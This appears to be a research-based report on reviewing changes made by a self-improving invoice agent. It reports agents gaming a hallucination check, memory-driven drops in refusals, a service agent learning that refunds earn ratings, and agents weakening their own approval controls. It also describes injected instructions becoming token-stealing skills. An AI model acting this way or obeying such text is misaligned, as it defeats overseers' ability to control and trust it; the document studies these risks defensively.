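Agents write many scripts that they use once and discard. The reconciliation script in change (c) is different because the invoice agent keeps it and runs it every month. To do that, the agent must be able to run code and store files, and none of its three approved tools allows this. The original review should have covered these abilities if the harness provided them from the start, but if they were added later, that was a bigger change than any single script.

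If the review covered tools that agents write for themselves, a script could count as a change in capability when the agent writes it, saves it or first uses it for another purpose.

Writing a throwaway script changes little about what an agent can do. The agent could already write such a script, and the script runs under the same permissions as the agent's other actions. It could do damage in a single run, but so could a series of ordinary tool calls. Reviewing every throwaway script would mean reviewing most of the agent's daily work.

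Saving the script matters more, because it will then affect tasks that nobody has thought of yet. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, says that safety work starts when saving a procedure changes its "provenance, authority, scope, privacy, or recoverability". In (c), the agent's one-off guess about how to match payments becomes the firm's monthly procedure. If the guess is wrong, deleting the script after six months won't correct the accounts.

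Some designers build systems that separate using tools from changing them. *Position* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework called A-Evolve, in which the agent's tools are read-only while it works on a task. In a separate phase, the system proposes and tests changes to the tools, then commits or rejects them.

Reusing a saved script for another purpose can be risky even if the file hasn't changed. Suppose the reconciliation script ignores differences of less than one euro. This may be fine for supplier invoices but wrong for tax payments. The script's fingerprint would still match the approved copy, so a content check would not detect the problem.

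A script should therefore be checked when the agent saves it, and again when the agent wants to use it for a new purpose. For the second check, the firm can record which data and accounts each script is meant to use, and have the harness give the script access only to those. The first check should cover anything a later session will load, because an agent can keep code in its memory notes as easily as in a skill folder.

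However, the check on saving a script shouldn't be so burdensome that scripts go unsaved. The agent would then write a new one every month, slightly different each time, and nobody would read any of them. A saved script at least gives a person something to read and test once.

### Flawed tools and unsafe reuse

The main evidence on how these tools go wrong comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses "misevolution" to mean cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself cause unintended harm, and reports tests for it in agents' tools, memories, workflows and models.

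There were 25 test cases for tools, each built around a known type of security weakness. In one, a user asked the agent to unpack an archive into a folder, and the agent could save a tool for the job. The user then asked it to unpack another archive, which might contain a file whose path pointed outside the folder, to the system's list of user accounts. A well-written tool would check the paths before unpacking. The invoice agent could face the same problem if a supplier sent invoices in an archive.

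The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the second task safely. It separated failures where the saved tool was flawed from those where the agent used a sound tool unsafely, usually by leaving out a security check.

| Model | Unsafe outcomes | Flawed tool | Unsafe use of a sound tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
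| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

Even a perfect review of each tool when it was saved would have prevented only the failures in the third column. Agents would still have acted unsafely in 31% of cases with tools that had nothing wrong with them. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

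The averages don't describe ordinary work, because every case targeted a weakness. The best and worst models differ by only five of the 25 cases, and the model with the best score was also the judge. An agent that wrote a new script for the second task might have made the same mistakes, so the figures don't show how much of the danger comes from reuse.

Agents also make tools by wrapping other people's code. Shao and colleagues created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, then asked agents to turn each sample into a tool. The best of the six models, Qwen3-235B, refused 27 samples (7.28%), and GPT-4o refused one.

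Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose to 69.0% when the instructions told the agent to check whether the project was safe and to refuse if it wasn't. So the model could recognise much of the malicious code but usually didn't check for it otherwise. A firm should add such an instruction, since it's easy to do, but the agent would still have wrapped nearly a third of the malicious samples. The refusal rate for malicious code also doesn't show how often the instruction would make an agent reject harmless code.

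### Habits from past successes

A saved record of what worked can change an agent's behaviour as much as a saved script. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software repair tasks and summarise the strategies it used. When they then asked it to write harmful programs, it refused 99.4% of requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of requests on which it produced the harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

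Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, but the agent remained much less safe than it had been with no memory.

In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent dealt with customers for 100 rounds and took a safety test every ten rounds. Its test results were stable until round 60, when they collapsed. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. An invoice agent could similarly form a habit of paying early if a supplier thanked it warmly for doing so.

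Shao and colleagues wrote records of past successes in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. The models then put what had earned approval ahead of the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the records. The experiment shows what misleading memories can do, but it doesn't measure how often agents acquire them, because the researchers supplied the records.

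Safety also declined in the other two areas. Models became less safe after training on data they had generated, and a coding agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% when software optimised its workflow for performance alone.

### A test on a later model

The models in Shao and colleagues' experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write safer tools. In August, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published *Practice Makes Unsafe*, a related test on a newer model, which studied whether a harmful procedure can remain in use after the request that produced it. In their main example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends a project's environment files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Many tasks later, someone asks for the project's standard scripts, and the agent follows the saved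 skill and sends the files again. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

Mao and colleagues ran 25 series of 21 tasks. Each series alternated malicious tasks with related harmless ones and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. They erased everything between tasks except the skill library, so any harm in the new session must have come through a saved skill. They tested 21 combinations of learning method and agent (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes or OpenClaw).

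The agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations. In 19 of them, the agents opened one of these skills in the new session, and in 15 they caused harm there. Agents that saved nothing caused almost no harm in the new session. This is strong evidence for treating a script as a change once an agent saves it.

These agents had first carried out malicious tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced those tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. An agent that received only harmless requests would therefore face much less of this risk, although Shao and colleagues showed that agents also write flawed tools while doing harmless work. Most of the increase in harm came from the first three malicious tasks, so even brief misuse could be enough.

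Learning increased harm on malicious tasks in 17 of the 21 combinations. An owner who measured only performance might not notice, because learning also improved the success rate on harmless tasks in 15 of them.

Shao and colleagues suggested checking a tool both when the agent saves it and when the agent reuses it, but they didn't test this. Mao and colleagues later tested a similar method on OpenClaw. When the agent saves a skill, one model looks for unsafe steps and another deletes them. When the agent needs a skill, the system ranks risky ones lower, and it retires those that have repeatedly led to harm.

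| OpenClaw, average of two learning methods | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Checks on saving and reuse | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| The same, but testing each repaired skill first | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The checks prevented most of the harm, but at first they also removed steps that later tasks needed. In the third version, the system accepted a repaired skill only if it still worked on a few harmless tasks, which recovered nearly all the lost performance. The invoice firm could likewise test repaired skills on its past invoices before accepting them.

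Mao and colleagues ran all their agents on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which is older than the models a firm would choose today. The exact rates are therefore out of date, but the way harm passes through a saved skill doesn't depend on the model.

### OpenClaw and Hermes

In June 2026, Lin and colleagues compared OpenClaw and Hermes, two popular open-source assistants that do similar jobs. OpenClaw puts a proposed skill in a queue for a person to approve, while Hermes's background review saves skills by itself. Lin and colleagues wrote 40 attacks, ten for each of four goals: corrupting the agent's behaviour, exposing the system's secrets, exhausting its resources and collecting users' personal data. They ran each attack three times, with GPT-5 as the model.

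| Route | Attacks blocked | What blocked them |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, background review | 0 of 40 | Nothing, because this route bypasses the scanner |
| Hermes, installation from a skill hub | 1 of 40 | A security scanner |
| OpenClaw | 40 of 40 | The queue for human approval |

The paper's abstract places the scanner's one success on the self-improvement route, but the detailed results place it on the installation route.

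In one attack, a document contained hidden instructions to steal login tokens. Hermes's background review turned the instructions into a skill that appeared to check whether a token was valid, but sent the token to an outside address. Hermes scans skills from outside but by default trusts those it wrote. This is a mistake, because an agent bases its skills on what it has read, and the invoice agent reads emails from strangers.

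Scanning the agent's own skills would probably not have helped much, because the scanner missed nearly everything it did examine. When a model rewrites an attacker's instructions as ordinary code, the result contains little that looks suspicious.

OpenClaw's queue held all 40 proposals, a perfect score, but the experiment didn't test whether a person would have rejected them. A busy reviewer might well have approved a tool for checking tokens. The score shows that a queue prevents skills from taking effect unseen, which is valuable, but not that people can tell good skills from bad ones.

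Hermes's score also needs careful interpretation, because an attack counted as successful if the harmful skill remained in the library, whether or not the agent later used it. Mao and colleagues found that agents write unsafe skills much more often than they cause harm with them.

Their results also suggest that the queue, rather than some other feature of OpenClaw, explains the difference. When their learning methods wrote skills straight into OpenClaw's library, it acquired unsafe skills, as the other agents had, and with one method it caused harm in 28% of tasks in the new session. A firm that uses Hermes can get a similar queue by turning on the approval setting.

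### Whether tool libraries only grow

Lin and colleagues also make a broader claim, that self-improving agents gain capabilities and almost never lose them. They call this the capability ratchet, after the mechanism that lets a wheel turn only one way. If *T*ₜ is the set of tools in the library at time *t*, the strict version of the claim is

$$T_t \subseteq T_{t+1}$$

so that every tool in today's library is also in tomorrow's.

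According to one argument, agents keep the tools that help them finish tasks, and a tool that can do more is usually more helpful. A safety check takes time and sometimes blocks a task, so by this measure it looks like a bad tool. Over many rounds, agents accumulate powerful tools and drop safety checks, and each new tool can combine with all the old ones.

Skill libraries do not always grow. Li's survey of skill libraries lists merging and pruning among the ten basic operations, and A-Evolve can also prune tools. Alzahrani followed a medical researcher's agent, which had seven fewer skill files in December than in late May.

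Hermes has a maintenance program called the curator, which archives skills the agent wrote but no longer uses. A Nous Research page gives the default limit as 30 days without use in one place and 90 in another. CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills* found 90 in a trial. The curator can also merge overlapping skills, but this is off by default. A ledger records changes to skills and lets the owner undo individual edits.

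Lin and colleagues state that neither assistant lets learned skills expire or supports rolling them back. But they tested version 0.15.1, and Claw Times reports that the curator was released on April 30 in version 0.12. Some of the features that Nous Research now describes may have been added after the test.

There is better support for a weaker version of the claim, that dangerous tools stay in the library as long as they are useful. Hermes's curator archives skills because they are unused, not because they are risky. A skill that leaks a password every day would stay, while the invoice agent's monthly reconciliation script could be archived after 30 days unless a scheduled job named it.

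Revising a skill doesn't reliably remove the danger either. Mao and colleagues found that when an agent updated its skills from a mixture of harmless and malicious tasks, about as much harm carried over as when it learned from the tasks separately. The updated skills kept the unsafe step along with the useful revisions.

Retiring skills because they caused harm makes the agent less likely to open unsafe skills, but it also reduces the number of harmless tasks the agent completes. When Mao and colleagues removed this feature from the first version of their checks, the agent opened unsafe skills in 17.3% of tasks in the new session, up from 8.7%. It also completed 60.7% of the harmless tasks, up from 40.7%. The system had been retiring skills that were both useful and dangerous, and an owner who saw only the completion rate would want them back. Lin and colleagues describe this pressure, although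 the owner can resist it.

The paper's argument about safety checks has less support. The paper explains why an agent might discard its own checks but doesn't measure how often this happens. The firm can avoid the problem by keeping its checks in the harness, where the agent's library can't replace them.

Removing a tool doesn't always remove the capability. A skill in Hermes's archive is still on the disk, so an agent that can run commands may be able to restore it. Even if the firm deletes the reconciliation script completely, the agent can write another one next month. To stop it from matching payments, the firm has to withdraw the agent's access to the payment records.

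Deletion is still worthwhile because it removes a particular flawed or malicious version and forces the agent to start again. The firm could also give every self-written tool an expiry date, after which the agent can't use it until someone approves it again. If the reconciliation script expired every year, reapproving it would take the finance staff perhaps an hour, and they would check it against the firm's current payment rules.

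## Changes to the agent's own rules and checks

An expiry date on the reconciliation script is useful only if the agent can't extend it. Most of the six changes to the invoice agent affect what it can do and leave the firm's controls in place to catch a mistake. In change (f), however, the agent edits one of those controls, the file that lists which actions need approval.

### Limits and judges

Some controls limit what the agent may do, and others help the firm judge whether the agent is working properly.

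| Control | Purpose | What could happen if the agent changed it |
|---|---|---|
| List of actions that need approval | Limits | Payments go out without anyone releasing them |
| Fingerprints of approved tools | Limits | An altered tool passes as the approved one |
| Expiry dates on self-written tools | Limits | An old script runs for years without review |
| Past invoices used as test cases | Judges | A worse version of the agent passes its test |
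| Log of payments and changes | Judges | Nobody can work out what went wrong |

Weakening a control is usually worse than adding a tool, because it also makes later changes more dangerous. Suppose ten harmful changes are proposed in a year and a reviewer would stop nine of them. If the agent switches off the review at the start of the year, all ten take effect instead of one.

Some changes belong in both groups. Change (f) weakens a control and also lets the agent release payments, which it couldn't do before. In doubtful cases, the firm can ask whether a change makes a later mistake less likely to be noticed or stopped. A note in the agent's memory to ignore small price differences has this effect, even though it isn't in a settings file.

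### Why a goal-directed system would protect its goals

Alignment researchers studied such changes long before language-model agents existed, using idealised agents that always choose the action that best serves a goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have several drives, including one to preserve their goals. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Suppose an agent's goal is to pay suppliers on time. If someone changed that goal to spending as little as possible, the agent would start paying late. That outcome is bad by the agent's present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

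Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put this argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, an agent chooses both what to do next and what goals it will have afterwards. It picks the option with the highest expected value

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u(h_k)\right]$$

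where *h*ₖ is everything that has happened up to step *k*, and *u* scores it from 0 to 1 according to the agent's goals. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The agents differ in which goals they use for scoring and in how they predict their own behaviour.

| Agent | Goals used to score the future | Does it foresee how a change would alter its behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
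| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | It makes no difference | Switches to goals that are always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Those it has now | No | Indifferent, so may change itself by accident |
| Realistic | Those it has now | Yes | Avoids changes that its present goals count as harmful |

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it reset its own goals. A hedonistic agent can give itself a score of 1 at every step, whatever happens on the board. If *γ* is 0.9, *V* is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest value possible. A realistic agent doesn't change its goals, because it foresees that it would then stop trying to win, which is worse by its present goals.

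But a realistic agent might still edit the approval list. Everitt and colleagues note that their proof doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to get a high reward without winning. The approval list is likewise outside the agent's goals. If the goal is to pay on time and approvals cause delays, change (f) serves the goal. Stable goals protect the controls only if those goals give the controls some weight.

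Realistic agents also resist correction. If the firm had specified the wrong goal, the agent would try to keep it.

### Corrigibility and the systems an agent builds

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. It must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

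Soares and colleagues would prefer an agent that has no incentive to get round its controls. They reject penalising the agent for tampering, because it would still have a reason to look for ways round the wording of the penalty. If the firm penalised edits to the approval list, for example, the agent might split a large payment into several small ones that don't need approval.

They examined one attempt to build such an agent, called utility indifference. The agent has a goal *U*_N for normal work and a goal *U*_S for shutting down safely once someone presses a button. After choosing an action *a*, it values the outcome as

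$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

with the correction

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a]$$

On average, *f*(*a*) cancels *U*_S, so the agent expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore won't give up anything to keep people away from the button. But it won't give up anything to remain easy to shut down either, because *U*_S has dropped out of the calculation. Suppose it is writing a program to send payments overnight, and making the program obey the stop button would take an extra minute. The agent will skip that work to save the minute, however much damage an unstoppable program could do.

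Another flaw in the formula is that the agent plans as though nobody will press the button, so it can gain by arranging for someone to press it whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements. They also doubted that an agent should preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else, since it might then waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

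All these results depend on the agent perfectly maximising an explicit goal. Everitt and colleagues also assume that it can make any change to itself at any time and knows what the change will do. A language-model agent has no explicit formula for its goals, and its behaviour can shift with the wording of a skill. The theorems therefore don't show that the invoice agent would defend its goals or resist correction.

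The requirement about new systems carries over more easily, because it matters even if the agent has no goals. If the invoice agent writes a script and schedules it to run every night, the script may keep running after staff stop the agent. The firm should therefore make sure that its stop command also stops every job the agent has scheduled.

### Proving that a change is safe

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first described in 2003, is an idealised agent that may rewrite any part of its own code. Its only safeguard is that it must prove, before each rewrite, that the change will increase its expected utility.

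Nobody can meet that standard for a language-model agent. Even a simple addition, such as a tool for running tests, may help one model and confuse another, and no known mathematical method can predict which will happen.

There is also a difficulty in principle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that acts only when it has proved, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. To approve the successor without checking every future action, the agent has to accept that

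$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi \text{ is true}$$

for statements *φ* that it hasn't yet proved. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a consistent system *T* can prove this only for statements that it can already prove outright. An agent that reasons in *T* therefore can't give general approval to a successor that also reasons in *T*. It can approve one that uses a weaker system, but then each generation has to be weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways round the problem and left it open for agents that deal in probabilities.

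The invoice agent doesn't reason by formal proof, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but its owner has a looser version of the same problem. If the agent reviews its own next version, the review is only as reliable as the agent, and any blind spot in the old version can pass into the new one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with a single coding agent that has one tool for running commands and one for editing files. The language model stays fixed, but the agent can change the code around it, including its tools and the way it works through a task. Each round has four steps:

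1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent analyses the logs of its own tests and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the rate on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the gains came from better tools. For example, the original editing tool could only overwrite a whole file, but a later version could replace a single passage.

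The improvements also worked with another model. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. A firm that tested only the model would miss that difference, because it comes entirely from code that the agent wrote.

The system had several parts of ordinary change control. It tested every change and kept a record of which agent produced which, so the researchers could go back to an earlier version. But no person approved individual changes. The researchers relied instead on sandboxes, time limits and monitoring, and reported no harmful behaviour in the agents.

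In a separate run meant to stop agents from inventing tool results, the top-scoring agent defeated the check without solving the problem, outscoring an agent that had made honest progress. Such cheating was more common when agents could see the code that scored them.

The agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues propose letting later versions edit these rules. They also suggest keeping one part of the system fixed so that it can evaluate and halt the rest. The two ideas are compatible only if the tests and the power to stop the system stay in the fixed part.

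Later systems have made more of the process editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, so there is no natural pause for review. The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. That measure could favour a change that looks unhelpful today but leads to better agents later, which a reviewer looking at one change at a time would find hard to assess.

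It is more serious for an agent to edit the test that accepts changes than the procedure that proposes them. A bad proposal procedure wastes effort, but a sound test will still reject most of what it produces. If the agent can weaken the test, no later step will catch the bad changes that pass.

### Safeguards as targets of optimisation

Lin and colleagues argue that when a system can redesign itself, any safeguard built into it becomes something to optimise, like every other part. They call this optimizer-optimizee collapse, because the system doing the optimising is also the one being optimised. They write the state of an agent at step *t* as *θ*ₜ, which covers its model, memory, tools and architecture, and each update as

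$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, \tau_t, r_t)$$

where *τ*ₜ is what the agent did and *r*ₜ is the feedback it received. In an ordinary system, engineers control the update rule *f*. In a self-designing system, parts of *f* are inside *θ*, so an update can change the rule for later updates. If a permission check is also inside *θ*, an update can change that too.

This doesn't require an agent that wants to escape its controls. If the firm tries out variations of the invoice agent's settings and keeps whichever version processes the most invoices, one that skips human approval will win. More generally, suppose a safeguard costs *k* points of score and prevents harm worth *L* points, but only a share *w* of the harm shows up in the score. Removing the safeguard raises the score when

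$$k > wL$$

The firm may not discover a fraudulent payment until months later, after it has scored the agent. In that case *w* is close to zero, so removing a safeguard that causes even a short delay will raise the agent's score.

The firm could raise *w* by including attempted frauds in the tests and deducting points for each one the agent pays. This helps only with the kinds of fraud the firm thought to include.

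A self-evolving agent can change every component, including its defences, only if its designers allow it to. Lin and colleagues describe self-evolving agents as having no fixed anchors, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive rules stayed fixed, and in Lin and colleagues' own tests OpenClaw's queue for human approval held every harmful skill. They rate the threats to self-designing agents as critical at every stage, but they base this rating on an analysis of possible attacks, and it doesn't measure how often safeguards fail.

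A check kept outside the agent can still fail if it relies on information that the agent supplies. If the firm tests the invoice agent by reading the agent's own log of payments, the agent can pass by writing a log that looks correct even when the payments were wrong. The firm should take the payment figures from the bank instead.

### Whether an agent should ever change its approval process

The simplest protection is a rule that an agent can never change its own approval process. If the agent can rewrite the process, it can remove the approval requirement and then make any other change without approval. The firm is then relying on the agent's good behaviour.

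Even a well-behaved agent may make a harmful edit, because the idea for the edit can come from outside. The invoice agent reads emails from strangers, and one of those emails might contain instructions to take payments off the list. Ordinary change control separates the author of a change from its approver partly because deceiving both is harder than deceiving one.

One objection is that approval lists need maintenance. If a software update renames the payment function, the old entry no longer matches anything, and the agent may be the first to notice. Soares and colleagues would want it to repair or report the fault. The rule still allows the agent to describe the problem and draft a correction, which a member of staff then applies. Until then, the harness should block any action it doesn't recognise, so that the delay holds up some invoices but doesn't let an unapproved payment through.

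Some edits only make the rules stricter, and it seems excessive to wait for a signature on those. Let *F* be the set of actions the agent can take without approval now, and *F*′ the set after the edit. The harness could accept the edit automatically if

$$F' \subseteq F$$

so that the agent gains no new freedom. This is a reasonable exception, with one risk. An agent that required approval for every email it opened would bury the staff in requests. The firm should therefore tell staff about each automatic change and let them reverse it. The exception also shouldn't cover edits to the list of people who can approve things.

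A harder objection to answer is that requiring a manager's signature may not change much. The agent writes the proposal, so it can describe a large change as a small one. The harness can help by generating the description from the edit. A manager can tell what they are approving from "payments under €5,000 will no longer need approval", but not from "update payment settings". Some managers will still sign without reading. Even then, the firm will have a record of who approved the change and can undo it, and the agent can't make the change while nobody is watching.

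The Gödel machine suggests a more ambitious objection, that an agent might design a better approval process than people can, and should be free to adopt it once it has good evidence. A language-model agent's evidence would have to come from tests, and an agent that is changing its own checks may also be changing those tests. The agent can still propose its design for the firm to compare with the old process on past cases. If the new process is better, the firm loses only the time the comparison takes.

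An agent may propose any change that loosens a control, but only a person should be able to make it. Protecting the approval list alone doesn't ensure this, because the agent might install a plugin whose hooks bypass the list, change the harness that reads it or use an administrator's password. So the firm has to stop the agent's account from changing the list, the harness or the programs that load them.

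### What developers tell their models

AI developers also write rules for how their models should treat human control. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct, which is 37 pages long according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's overriding objective is for people to keep meaningful control over AI, and that it forbids models from trying to evade human oversight. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), models must also accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

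That last requirement fits change (f) closely. If the invoice agent can't pay a supplier on time without editing the approval list, it should pay late. But Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft to train its models. It planned to revise the text after a public consultation and start using the new version in 2027.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's legitimate ability to oversee and correct AI systems, and not to seek power in unauthorised ways. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises often. In a 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue certain aims for their own sake, including avoiding shutdown and accumulating computing power, data or login credentials.

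The wording about aims pursued for their own sake doesn't cover an agent that collects an extra password to speed up the invoices, so the firm needs its own rule about which accounts the agent may use.

Developers disagree about what else such documents should contain. In the constitution, Anthropic treats Claude's moral status as an open question. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, argues that a model trained to think it may have rights will be harder to control. If he is right, one part of a document could make a model less likely to follow another, and developers would need to test for this instead of assuming that the model follows each rule separately.

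Written rules affect what a model tends to do, but only if the model recognises that they apply. It would probably recognise this if someone asked it to disable human oversight. But staff are more likely to ask the invoice agent to fix whatever is holding up payments, and then editing the approval list looks like an ordinary repair. The firm can test this by giving a copy of the agent write access to the list but no access to real money, creating a backlog of unapproved payments and asking the copy to clear it. If the copy edits the list, the developer's rules haven't covered this case. If it reports the backlog and stops, that is encouraging, but the firm should still remove the real agent's write access.

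## Which changes trigger a new review under current rules

Removing the agent's write access stops it from editing the approval list, but the firm still has to decide which of the agent's other changes need a new review. NIST's catalogue leaves that decision to each organisation. Regulators have set firmer rules for cloud services sold to the US government, medical devices that contain AI, and high-risk AI systems in the European Union. These rules don't normally bind a firm that runs an invoice agent for its own use, but the firm can still apply their tests.

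### FedRAMP's four types of change

FedRAMP certifies cloud services for US federal agencies. Under its *Significant Change Notification* (2026), part of a rulebook launched on June 24, the provider sorts each significant change into one of four types. It first checks whether the change would move the service to a different certification class, then whether the change is routine, and then whether it is transformative. If none of these applies, the change is classed as adaptive.

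| Type | Main tests | What the provider does | FedRAMP's AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class change | The service moves to another certification class | Gets a new assessment | None |
| Routine recurring | Ordinary upkeep or minor patches, with no major effect on availability and no need for executive approval | Sends no notice | None |
| Transformative | Alters the service's risk profile, or needs major new design and testing, or needs extensive updates to security assessments | Sends notices at least 30 and 10 business days before starting, within 5 after finishing and within 5 after checking the result | Adding an AI capability that affects federal customer data in a new way, such as through a new outside service |
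| Adaptive | Needs small changes to security plans, some careful planning and a check afterwards | Sends a notice within 10 business days after finishing | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services |

FedRAMP expects most changes that don't happen regularly to be adaptive, so customers will usually hear about a change after the provider has made it. They get about six weeks' warning of a transformative change. In an emergency, the provider can make a transformative change immediately and supply the notices and the assessment afterwards. The invoice firm could copy that exception for urgent security fixes.

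The two AI examples are newer than the rest of the scheme. FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, a draft from May 2025, had most of the same tests and examples but none about AI. The new examples depend on where customers' data goes, which works for changes such as the "send" function and web browsing, but less well for a change of model, which can make the same tools more dangerous even if no data moves.

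Some of FedRAMP's examples of routine changes would also mislead an agent's owner. They include updated firewall rules and refreshed access tokens, which usually are routine for an ordinary cloud service. For the invoice agent, a new firewall rule could give it access to the whole web, and a new token with broader permissions could add tools. FedRAMP told providers in the 2025 draft not to use its examples as a checklist, and noted that a change might be transformative for one service but not another.

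### Why FedRAMP stopped requiring permission

Under the older process, providers had to request approval for significant changes in advance. FedRAMP's February 2026 post *Delivering Significant Change* describes this as one of the largest reasons companies built separate government versions of their services. The White House budget office had already told FedRAMP not to encourage separate versions, because agencies benefit from sharing the security maintenance and new features that a company gives its main product. Providers can use the new process now, and from January 2027 they must use it to keep a certification, though there is a grace period.

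The argument is good for cloud services, because a government version that waits months for permission may also wait months for a security fix. But it depends on providers classifying their own changes honestly. A provider that labels a transformative change as adaptive avoids a six-week wait and tells its customers only after the work is done.

FedRAMP limits this temptation by requiring providers to keep records of how they classified each change and show them to FedRAMP on request. Each notice must also explain the classification, include an impact analysis and give the approver's name and title. If a provider is under a corrective action plan, FedRAMP can also bring back advance approval for that provider alone.

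An agent that turned on web browsing overnight couldn't send a valid notice by itself, because it would have no approver to name. FedRAMP's rules assume that a company with competent security staff has already decided to make the change. Once its own developers have a good record, the invoice firm could use notices for their changes and still require approval for the agent's changes.

### Approving described changes in advance

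The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get changes approved in advance. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), the manufacturer includes a predetermined change control plan in its initial marketing application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

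A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. It describes the planned modifications, sets out the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assesses their impact. For the invoice agent, a short plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | The agent may add libraries for reading files, from the firm's internal store only |
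| Method | Staff run the new version on 200 past invoices, and reject it if it misreads more of them than the old version or opens a network connection |
| Impact | A misread amount could cause a wrong payment, but a person still releases each payment |

The PDF library in (a) could then go into use without a new review if it passed the tests. A library that failed them would fall outside the plan, even if its type and source were allowed.

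FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens dates it to August 18, 2025, and notes that FDA guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties. An earlier final version came out in December 2024. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the current version covers all three main routes to market and includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission.

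Unlike a limit on what an agent can reach, the plan also specifies how to test each change, so it deals better with changes that add no permission but alter how well the agent works. Its main weakness is that someone has to describe the changes in advance. A reviewer can assess a plan that covers "file-reading libraries from our own store", but not one that covers "any skill the agent finds useful".

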